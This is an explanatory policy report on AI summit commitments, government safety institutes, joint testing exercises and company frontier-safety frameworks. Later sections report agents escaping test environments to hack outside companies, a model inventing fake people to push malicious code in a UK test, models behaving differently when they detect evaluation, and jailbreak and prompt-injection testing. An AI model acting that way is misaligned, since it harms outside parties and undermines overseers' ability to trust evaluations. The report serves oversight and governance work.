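# International summit commitments on advanced AI risk: what has been promised and what could be

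## What a summit commitment is and which risks it addresses

Since November 2023, heads of government, ministers and leaders of AI companies have met repeatedly to agree on what to do about the dangers of the most capable AI systems. Most meetings produced a written text, such as a declaration, joint statement, open call or list of company promises. A summit commitment is a promise that states or companies make in such a text, whether leaders adopt the text at the meeting or issue it around that time.

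At a two-day summit on advanced AI, a leader can commit his or her own government on the spot, get other governments to state an intention, and invite companies to sign something. Anything that needs a law has to be passed at home afterwards. The first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in England, illustrates these limits. In its account to the UK Parliament, the British government listed among the results a declaration, a report on the state of the science under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a new AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. Britain could found and fund the institute alone, but the declaration needed the assent of 28 countries and the European Union, and it set none of them a task with a deadline.

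The main meetings so far are these; another follows in Geneva in June 2027.

| Meeting | Date | Host or convener | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration; Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
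| New Delhi | February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |
| United Nations | 21 September 2026 | Norway and Finland | A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models |
| Paris | 9 November 2026 | France | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security |
| Bridgetown | 23 November 2026 | Barbados and the United Nations | No negotiated text planned |

The French presidency (Élysée) calls the November text from Paris the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Government of the Netherlands calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

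### Frontier AI and the three risks

Most of the safety promises concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and plan a marketing campaign, so nobody can list all its uses in advance.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) describes such models as ones that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and also includes narrower systems that could do similar harm. The word "today's" is ambiguous. If it means November 2023, the definition covers nearly every leading model released since, along with many cheap ones. If it means whenever the definition is applied, only the current leaders are covered, and last year's model drops out as soon as a better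 one appears, even though it has become no safer. Drafters can avoid this problem by using a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that requires a stated response once a model reaches it, regardless of how the model ranks against others.

Misuse, where a person does deliberate harm with a model's help, is one of the three risks that come up most often. At Bletchley, governments singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. Three years later the signatories of the Paris Call named cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The worry in each case is that the model supplies skill or labour the attacker lacks. It might find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it, or guide an untrained person through laboratory steps that a specialist would know. Misuse is harder to manage with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download,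 run and alter, because the developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already saved.

Loss of control, which can occur without an attacker, is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. The language used for this risk has become more direct. The Bletchley signatories wrote of "unintended issues of control", while those in Paris in 2026 wrote of "loss of control" and tied it to the growing autonomy of models.

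Events in 2026 contributed to that. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out a task through a long series of their own actions) had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three other firms. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders cited AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems" as a reason to act. The incidents meet the first half of the definition of loss of control, since the agents did what their operators did not want, but that does not settle whether the operators could have stopped them in time. The incidents also make the two risks harder to separate, because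 the hacking skill that makes a model useful to a criminal also lets an agent break out of a test. Testing for that skill therefore provides information about both risks.

Economic disruption is a different sort of problem because it happens even when AI systems function exactly as their makers intended. Jobs, incomes and public revenue change as AI takes over work. No safety test would catch this, and the remedies (taxes, benefits, training) belong to national governments. Promises about AI and work also tend to come from different summits than promises about weapons or loss of control. An analysis from eTrade for all found that the Paris statement of February 2025 moved attention from long-term risks towards nearer ones such as jobs and consumer protection. The September 2026 call and the Paris Call of that November contain nothing on employment.

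### Political commitments and treaties

Nearly everything in the table is a political commitment, meaning a promise that, unlike a treaty, is not binding under international law. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, is working on a definition of non-binding agreements. The provisional version, which Fife (2026) explained on behalf of the drafting committee in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, has three elements: the agreement is in writing, the participants are states or international organisations, and the agreement "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. The words "as such" leave room for indirect legal effects. For instance, a non-binding text may help lawyers interpret an existing treaty or have binding effects under a country's own law.

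The committee deliberately excluded private entities from its definition. Companies sign AI summit texts alongside presidents, but a company's signature is a public promise, not a non-binding international agreement in the committee's sense. What anyone can do if the company breaks that promise depends on national law.

Under the US State Department's guidance, *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character*, whether a document is legally binding depends on the parties' intent, as shown by its language and context, rather than on its title. Verbs are also a poor guide. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) examined more than 800 joint statements and communiqués issued by the White House and State Department. They found "will" in 84% of them and "shall" in 12%, although the State Department advises negotiators to avoid both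 words in non-binding documents. The phrase "we commit" in the Paris Call follows the same common practice, so it does not indicate whether the document is legally binding.

A treaty goes through more steps than a summit commitment. Negotiators settle a text and governments sign it, but for most treaties signing only signals an intention to join. Each state then ratifies the treaty, or formally consents to be bound by it, usually after its legislature has agreed. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it. From then on, international law limits how a party may withdraw and gives the other parties remedies for a breach.

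The only existing AI treaty shows how long ratification can take. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists one ratification, by the EU, twenty months after the first signatures. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and then about three more months, according to the Wikipedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. By comparison, the September 2026 call, which needed no ratification, had the backing of 32 states and the European Commission within two months, as UN News reported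 in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

### Why governments choose the weaker form

Summit commitments are usually not treaties, partly because of their format. Leaders issue a joint statement during a meeting or at the end of it, and, as Bradley and colleagues point out, that leaves no time for a parliament to ratify anything. Domestic politics explains much of the rest. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present. President Clinton's administration sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year and President Obama's about five; President Biden's had sent three in total by the end of 2022. In 2015, Secretary of State John Kerry told a congressional committee that the nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty because "you can't pass a treaty anymore".

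Officials also like non-binding texts because they can deal with almost any subject and a government can leave them with few consequences. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency told the same researchers that the agency prefers such texts because its funding might disappear, and then "we aren't bound to carry it out". A government that is unsure whether its AI institute will keep its budget has the same reason to prefer them. States may also want some experience with a fast-changing subject before they fix a rule. This is a good argument for AI, because a treaty that took two or three years to enter into force could describe models that nobody uses any more.

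No court can enforce a political commitment, and partners see it as a weaker signal of what a government will do. Officials therefore tend to ask for a binding text when they doubt the other side. For example, President George W. Bush first proposed a non-binding arms-reduction deal to Vladimir Putin, but Putin insisted on a legally binding one, partly because he wanted more assurance that the United States would comply.

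The difference between treaties and political commitments is easy to overstate, though. Treaties often lack enforcement too, and states keep both kinds of promise out of self-interest, reciprocity and concern for their reputation. How much a treaty would add therefore depends on the promise. If governments agree on a common format for publishing test results, each gains by using it once the others do, so a political commitment is enough. But if companies or countries agree to hold back a powerful model, anyone who breaks the promise while the rest keep it gets ahead, so a commitment that can be dropped without penalty gives the others little assurance. Several of the later proposals are of this second kind.

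Defenders of political commitments reply that these are a first step toward binding agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* partly supports this view, noting that non-binding instruments can create moral and political incentives to comply and can set out the terms of a later binding agreement. But binding agreements do not always follow. In competition law, the US Justice Department first sought binding agreements with foreign authorities, then grew more cautious and reserved them for partners it trusted.

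A promise can also gain force at home without becoming a treaty. The Obama administration carried out its side of the Iran deal using powers that Congress had already given it. In the case of the escaped agents, OpenAI and Anthropic could be fined up to 3% of yearly sales under EU law, whereas no summit text contains a penalty of that kind.

### Six questions for any commitment

Legal status is only part of what makes a promise strong or weak. The rest is in the drafting, and six questions bring it out:

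1. Whom does the commitment bind?
2. What must they do?
3. What triggers the duty?
4. By when must they act?
5. Who checks?
6. What follows from a breach?

The US Department of Energy's *International Commitments Primer* contains a similar requirement even for routine scientific agreements, which must specify what each party will do and include criteria for enforcement and performance.

Two invented sentences show the questions at work. Neither comes from a real text. The vague one reads:

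> Signatories will promote the responsible testing of advanced AI systems, as appropriate.

The commitment binds its signatories only to "promote" testing, which a minister could do in a speech. It has no trigger, because "as appropriate" lets each signatory decide whether action is called for. It also has no deadline, no compliance checks and no consequence for failing to comply, and it would be hard to say what counts as a breach.

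The precise one reads:

> Before a signatory company releases a model that has reached the cyberattack threshold in Annex A, it will give its home country's AI safety institute full access to the model for 30 days of testing. The institute will publish its main findings within the following 14 days. If a company releases such a model without this testing, signatory governments will buy no AI services from it for one year.

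Here, named companies must hand over a model if it reaches a capability threshold and they plan to release it, with a deadline based on the release date. A public institute does the checking, and a company that skips the test loses government contracts. A political commitment could include all of these terms, because governments can usually decide what they buy. The vague sentence would not oblige anyone to test a model, even in a ratified treaty.

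The precise sentence still has gaps. The company runs the early tests that show whether its model has reached the threshold, so it also controls whether its own duty takes effect. The duty never applies to a model the company uses only internally, which matters because the agents that escaped in 2026 were in testing. A government that keeps buying from a company in breach faces no consequences.

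## Coordinated safety testing: from Bletchley to the network of government institutes

The oldest promise in the summit series is that governments would test advanced AI models themselves, before and after release, and share their findings with one another. British and American officials have since tested models before their public release, and an international network of ten members has practised testing together. But testers get access only if companies agree, and in September 2026 the White House asked two companies to delay access for the British testers.

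### Two texts from Bletchley

The 28 countries that backed the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States and China, promised little about testing. Together with the EU, they said developers of frontier AI had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The governments' own agenda was to build a shared understanding of the risks and "respective risk-based policies" at home, supported by testing tools and public-sector expertise. The word "respective" meant that each country could choose its own methods, and none had to share test results with another. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024, according to the UK government.

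On the second day, a smaller group made the more specific promise: the leaders of ten countries and the EU, plus ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China was not among them. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement of what the session agreed, covers tests before and after a model's release. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries". They also planned to share results with other countries where a model would be used, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". The UK government presented this as a move away from relying on companies alone to judge their own models.

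Two details of that wording became important later. It gives the main role to the government of the country where the developer works, and every company present except France's Mistral was American or American-owned. It also makes sharing depend on what that government considers secure, so the US government can withhold a result on security grounds without breaking any promise in the statement.

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support Bengio's report on the state of the science, as the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records. A first version came out before the Seoul summit of May 2024, and later editions are titled *International AI Safety Report*. The report summarises existing research so that governments can start from the same evidence. It involves no model testing of its own, so it complements testing but does not replace it.

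### How a government tests a model before release

Britain and the United States both launched institutes around the time of the summit, and CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* counts them among the summit's major tangible results. Britain's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) sets out its early method, which shows what a government test involves.

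The institute first picks a model, because it cannot test everything. It estimates which systems are most likely to have harmful capabilities, using clues such as the computing power that went into training and how widely the developer will make the model available.

The company then has to provide access. An ordinary customer account is of limited use because filters block dangerous requests, which hides what the model could do without them. To help UK AISI work on their safeguards, Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of how the safeguards worked. The institute also switches some filters off in cyber tests. Outside reviewers have had less than a week for testing before some releases and more than 20 working days before others.

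Tests of dangerous abilities come next, usually starting with the cheapest. Automated question sets roughly measure what a model knows about, for example, microbiology. Specialists then probe the areas where it scored well. In an "uplift" study, researchers compare what people can do with the model's help and with an internet search alone. Agent tests give the model tools and a long task. For hacking, the task is often to break into a simulated computer network, called a cyber range.

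These tests soon become too easy for new models. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was better than earlier models at multi-step attacks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Claude Mythos was the first model to complete all of the institute's attack simulations. Once a model does so, the institute needs harder simulations to measure the next one. In November 2025, the institute estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the newest models have exceeded even that pace.

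Testers also try to defeat a model's safeguards, meaning the training and filters that should make it refuse harmful requests. In work for the Bletchley summit, the institute and a partner company used basic prompts to break the safeguards of then-current models immediately. More elaborate techniques took a couple of hours, and people with little skill could use them.

Finally, the institute gives its findings to the developer and publishes some of them. It keeps the details of its methods secret so that nobody can prepare a model for the test. A bad result can embarrass the developer or persuade it not to release the model, but the decision is the developer's, and the institute has no power to stop a launch. UK AISI calls itself a "secondary check", not a regulator. It disclaims responsibility for release decisions and does not aim to declare any system "safe".

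The British and American institutes shared their first joint test results in November 2024. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes "separate but complementary tests" of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. Anthropic had released the model the month before, so the public could use it before seeing the results. A joint test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December, according to UK AISI.

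### What happened when institutes tested the same model

The International Network, which links the national institutes, held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024 with the United States as chair. DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes* lists the founding members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members have run three joint exercises.

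| Exercise | Models | Subject of the tests | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual knowledge | 14, in one of the tests |
| Second, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Responses to harmful requests, using over 6,000 newly translated prompts | 10 |
| Third, results in July 2025 | Four anonymous models working as agents | Fraud and data leaks (about 1,500 tasks); hacking skills | 9, for fraud and leaks |

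The first exercise tested whether three institutes would get the same score from the same model, and they did not. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, Singapore measured 89.9% and the United States 96.4%, even though both teams used the same worked examples in their prompts. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answer in different ways. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

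A second gap came from deliberate choices. On the reading-comprehension test, which includes questions with no answer, Britain scored the model at 73.3 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and the United States at 82.7. The American team had spent more time improving its prompt and had the model reason step by step. If a rule had required extra safeguards at a score of 80, only the American result would have triggered them. Any international threshold therefore has to specify how hard testers must try to bring out a model's ability.

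In the second exercise, the institutes checked whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. The tests covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to get around a model's rules. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that acceptable responses averaged 85.1% for one of the two models tested and 73.7% for the other. Results were generally slightly worse in other languages than in English. Defences against jailbreaks were the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave an acceptable response only about half the time.

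The exercise also tested the use of another AI model to judge the answers, which evaluators often rely on because human marking is slow. Human markers disagreed with the AI judge on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Most often, the model had given a warning followed by harmful information, and the AI judge passed the answer because of the warning. Differences in national law also complicated the marking, since the same answer can be a failure in one country and harmless in another. One prompt tested whether the models would help to infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had already expired in Canada.

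The third exercise tested what agents do rather than what they answer. Agents received simulated tools, such as email or payment functions, and three kinds of task: an openly malicious request, an innocent request with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, and an innocent request that could go wrong, such as posting a list of messages that includes a password. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other, well below those in the second exercise. The pass rate reflects more than unsafe conduct, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or could not operate the tools. The AI judges also did worse than in the second exercise, disagreeing with humans on about 23% and 28% of cases.

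Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, giving the agents twice as much text to work through produced almost no extra successes. However, the agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. A low score could therefore mean either an agent that was bad at hacking or a faulty test, and it took reading the transcripts to tell which.

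In each exercise, participants stressed that they were studying methods, not certifying models. None of the three exercises covered biological or chemical weapons, and the first two used open-weight models, which the institutes could test without privileged access. The exercises showed that institutes can reconcile their results if they share code and transcripts. Sharing is much harder when the model is a company's unreleased product and the transcripts contain working attack code.

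### A new name and a different purpose

In December 2025 the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reported that the change reflected a "re-focus" of priorities and that Britain had become coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gave long-term priorities and the pace of AI development as the reasons.

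The founding statement, the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, set the goal of a common understanding of "AI safety risks and mitigations". Members now emphasise the science of measurement and the trust that businesses and governments need to adopt AI. This affects the exercises less than it might seem, because they were about method from the start. The bigger change is that the description of the work no longer includes reducing risk, and agreeing on how to measure a dangerous ability does not settle what anyone should do about it.

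UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points that the network's members agree on. Among other things, evaluators should define their purpose in advance, make tests repeatable, state how uncertain the results are, and consider other languages. The members left open how much to publish. Canada's institute later argued for openness by default, with exceptions for weapons-related data, cyber datasets and jailbreak methods.

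In 2026 the Network completed its first guidance document, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) links to a meeting in Seoul. The guidance is mainly for private and non-profit evaluators and covers how to choose tests, keep settings comparable and bring out a model's full ability. Members do not appear to have published a fourth joint exercise in 2026, though they plan further guidance on agents.

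The American institute also changed its name, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It did not take part in the second and third exercises but hosted the Network's San Diego meeting in December 2025. NIST (2026), its parent standards agency, said CAISI would use the Network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for rigorous measurement. That is normal for a national agency, but it can conflict with the Bletchley plan to share results abroad.

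### Who lets the testers in, and who pays them

The conflict became public in September 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without giving it to UK AISI. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also reported the decision. A British government spokesperson replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

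Later that month the White House asked both companies to hold new models back from the British institute until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that an official explained the request by saying, "Because they're American companies". The administration wanted to secure American systems before foreign partners saw the models. This is partly reasonable, because a model that finds unknown software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first. But Britain has the same need to protect its systems, and attackers abroad will not wait while the two governments test one after the other.

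The request lasted only weeks. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would keep its early access. According to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026), when asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The minister had to negotiate for access because nothing agreed at Bletchley gave Britain a right to it.

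The institutes also have unequal money and staff. UK AISI is part of the British science ministry, and Stan cites Bloomberg's description of it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* states that it had about two dozen researchers in February 2024 and more than 30 by May. Smaller institutes cannot match that, but the joint exercises suggest how they could share the work. Singapore ran the language tests, the other institutes translated the tasks and marked the answers, and Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. Dividing the work would save scarce staff, because not every member would have to test every model, and it would cover languages such as Telugu and Kiswahili, about which a single institute would learn little.

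Companies have fair reason to be cautious about outside testing, since anyone who can examine a model closely may be able to steal it, tamper with it or learn how to defeat its protections. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* accepts these risks but seeks to address them with common rules for secure access rather than by keeping evaluators out.

### What a clean result can rule out

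Even with full access, testers can find a danger more easily than they can rule one out. A model that writes working attack code has the ability to do so, but one that refuses or fails may lack the skill, the testers may have prompted it poorly, or it may have detected the test and behaved differently.

In the third joint exercise, one agent was asked to invent an identity and apply for an American social security number. It carried out the task while remarking that "such simulations" called for responsible use. In English alone, graders counted at least two such cases for one model and five for the other. Here the models' awareness of being tested made them look worse, since an agent that thinks nothing is real has less reason to refuse. In other tests, a model might behave better because it suspects that someone is watching. Testers cannot simply subtract this bias, because it can go in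 either direction.

A much more serious case came from UK AISI's tests in July 2026. The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press its maintainer for approval, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no real-world harm, but it could not establish when the agent understood that its targets were real.

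Newer models behaved better afterwards. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether this was because training had improved or because the models had become more aware of being evaluated. Test scores alone cannot show which explanation is right. Improvements from training should carry over into ordinary use, but good conduct that depends on recognizing a test may disappear outside it.

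Safety tests can also miss behaviour that emerges later. Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview shows that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when staff were using the model under monitoring inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that tests before release remain necessary but cannot be the main means of control. It favours release in stages, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

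The institutes have partial answers. They do not claim to certify models, so a clean result is less misleading than a safety label would be. They are also trying to make tests harder to recognise. One simulation of coding work inside an AI company was realistic enough that none of four models could reliably tell its transcripts from records of real use. Seah and colleagues recommend recording an agent's reasoning as well as the outcome, because the reasoning may show unsafe intentions or suspicion of a test even when the final action hides them. After the July incident, UK AISI began restricting internet access and building real-time monitoring, and planned an outside review by the evaluator METR. Containment makes realism harder to achieve, though, because the open internet access that made the test realistic also let the agent reach real people.

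### A model clause for coordinated testing

Rebecca Finlay, who leads the non-profit Partnership on AI, and Costa Rica's science minister Paula Bogantes Zamora led the safety discussions at a UN dialogue in July 2026. They want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, as Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, explains. Companies set thresholds of their own after Seoul, and the Paris Call of November 2026 returns to outside evaluation. An invented clause shows what a firmer promise among governments and companies could contain:

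> A signatory company will submit a model for testing if it is the company's most capable model so far, or if a Network institute requests it. At least 20 working days before release or company-wide internal use, the company will give institutes in two countries the finished model, a version without misuse filters, the model's reasoning records and details of its safeguards. The institutes will use a common protocol and exchange code and transcripts. Other signatory governments will accept their results and request further tests only on matters the first tests did not cover. No government will delay a partner institute's access by more than ten working days. The institutes will publish their main findings within 30 days of release, including any signs that the model recognised the tests. If a company skips the tests, signatory governments will not buy or use the model until two institutes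 have completed them.

| Question | Testing statement of 2023 | Model clause |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Ten governments and the EU, as a plan; companies support the aim | Signatory companies and governments |
| To do what? | See that outside tests happen; share results where appropriate | Give defined access, test to a common protocol, accept results |
| What triggers it? | A frontier model, with no further definition | A company's most capable model, or an institute's request |
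| By when? | Before and after release, with no minimum period | 20 working days before release or wide internal use |
| Who checks? | Nobody | Institutes in two countries, which publish their findings |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing | Signatory governments stop buying and using the model |

Because the institutes have the right to request a model, a company's own early tests no longer determine whether the duty applies. Ten days would give the US government a head start to secure its systems, though a shorter one than it asked for in September. Accepting foreign results depends on the common protocol, and the pilot suggests that three willing teams can find and fix a scoring difference within weeks.

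Companies would object most to the waiting period. A rival may launch during those twenty working days, which are still too few to reveal behaviour that emerges over months of use. An institute could shorten the wait for a model that differs little from one it has already tested, but it should keep the monitoring after release. The clause would also achieve little without the United States, where most of the companies that attended the Bletchley session are based. By signing, the American government would give up the power to decide alone which allies see a new model and when.

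## Company risk limits: the Seoul commitments and how far they were kept

A government institute can find that a model is dangerous, but the company that built it still decides whether to release it. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish limits on risk in advance and to hold back any model they could not keep within them. Four more signed later. Twelve of the 20 published a framework, but only six frameworks combined thresholds with conditions for halting both development and release. By June 2026, four of those six companies had weakened or dropped a pledge to pause.

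### What the companies promised

AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces all eight commitments in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The first four contain the main promise. Each company agrees to assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also agrees to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it, and to explain how it will keep risks below them and what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The other four cover investment in better methods, internal responsibility and resources, public reporting, and the role of outsiders in checking.

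The stopping rule is strict for a summit text. It applies to development as well as release, and it makes no exception for a company whose rivals do not stop. It also "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which rules out a limit as vague as "unacceptable danger".

But each company writes its own thresholds, tests its own models and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. It takes advice from its home government only "as appropriate". The text also lets a company change its approach as the science develops, provided it publishes its reasons. That is sensible because nobody yet knows the best way to measure risk, but it also lets a company loosen a limit just as a model approaches it and still argue that it has kept its commitments.

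The only firm deadline was for publishing a safety framework, which each company was to do by the Paris summit of February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on which capabilities the company tests for and what it does when those capabilities reach set thresholds.

Nine of the first 16 signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The rest were Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined three days before the Paris summit.

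Two of China's best-known developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have not signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek did sign a domestic set of safety commitments in December 2024 with 16 other Chinese companies, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found them very similar to the international efforts.

At Seoul, 27 countries and the EU, but not China, aimed to develop shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Shared thresholds would have stopped each company from choosing its own, but in 2026 the leading companies still used separate definitions.

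### How a threshold works in practice

One framework still in use in 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It aims at "severe harm", defined as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds. These are the ones for cybersecurity:

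| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws | Protect the model from theft; add safeguards against misuse before release and against misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |

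OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI first applied the Critical rule in practice in August 2026. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It also isolated test environments, restricted internet access and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

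Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were expected to pause whatever had set it off. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covered.

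On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. Two days later the company released it as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the release's protections against harmful cyber use as much stronger. The company restricted the most powerful cyber functions, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged this would also block some legitimate defensive work.

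OpenAI's framework requires a halt to further development, yet some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. The framework allowed this only if those controls were the safeguards required at the Critical level. If they were a stopgap, all development should have stopped. OpenAI went from first suspicion to public release in four weeks. It had written the standard and decided for itself that it had met it, and no outsider had the authority to overrule that decision.

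The episode still counts in favour of frameworks. OpenAI had a commercial reason to hurry, yet it announced an unwelcome test result, accepted delays and spent heavily on monitoring. The threshold was not the only reason, because OpenAI also cited the break-in at Hugging Face by its own agents, which did not involve Astra.

Google signed the same commitments but applies its limits at a different point. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) uses "alert thresholds" to flag a model before it reaches a critical level. It also introduced lower "tracked" levels, which trigger a proportionate review once a risk is significant. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, notes that the update raised the security standard for models that criminals could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-funded groups.

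For misuse risks, though, Google DeepMind has to show that its safeguards are adequate before it releases a model externally. It can keep developing the model and using it internally without doing so, as long as it secures the model against theft. OpenAI's Critical rule, by contrast, applies during development. If Astra had been a Google model, the same test result would not have triggered the same halt.

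### Who published, and what they published

Most signatories had published a framework by about the deadline. In March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (still a draft). Six signatories had published none: 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

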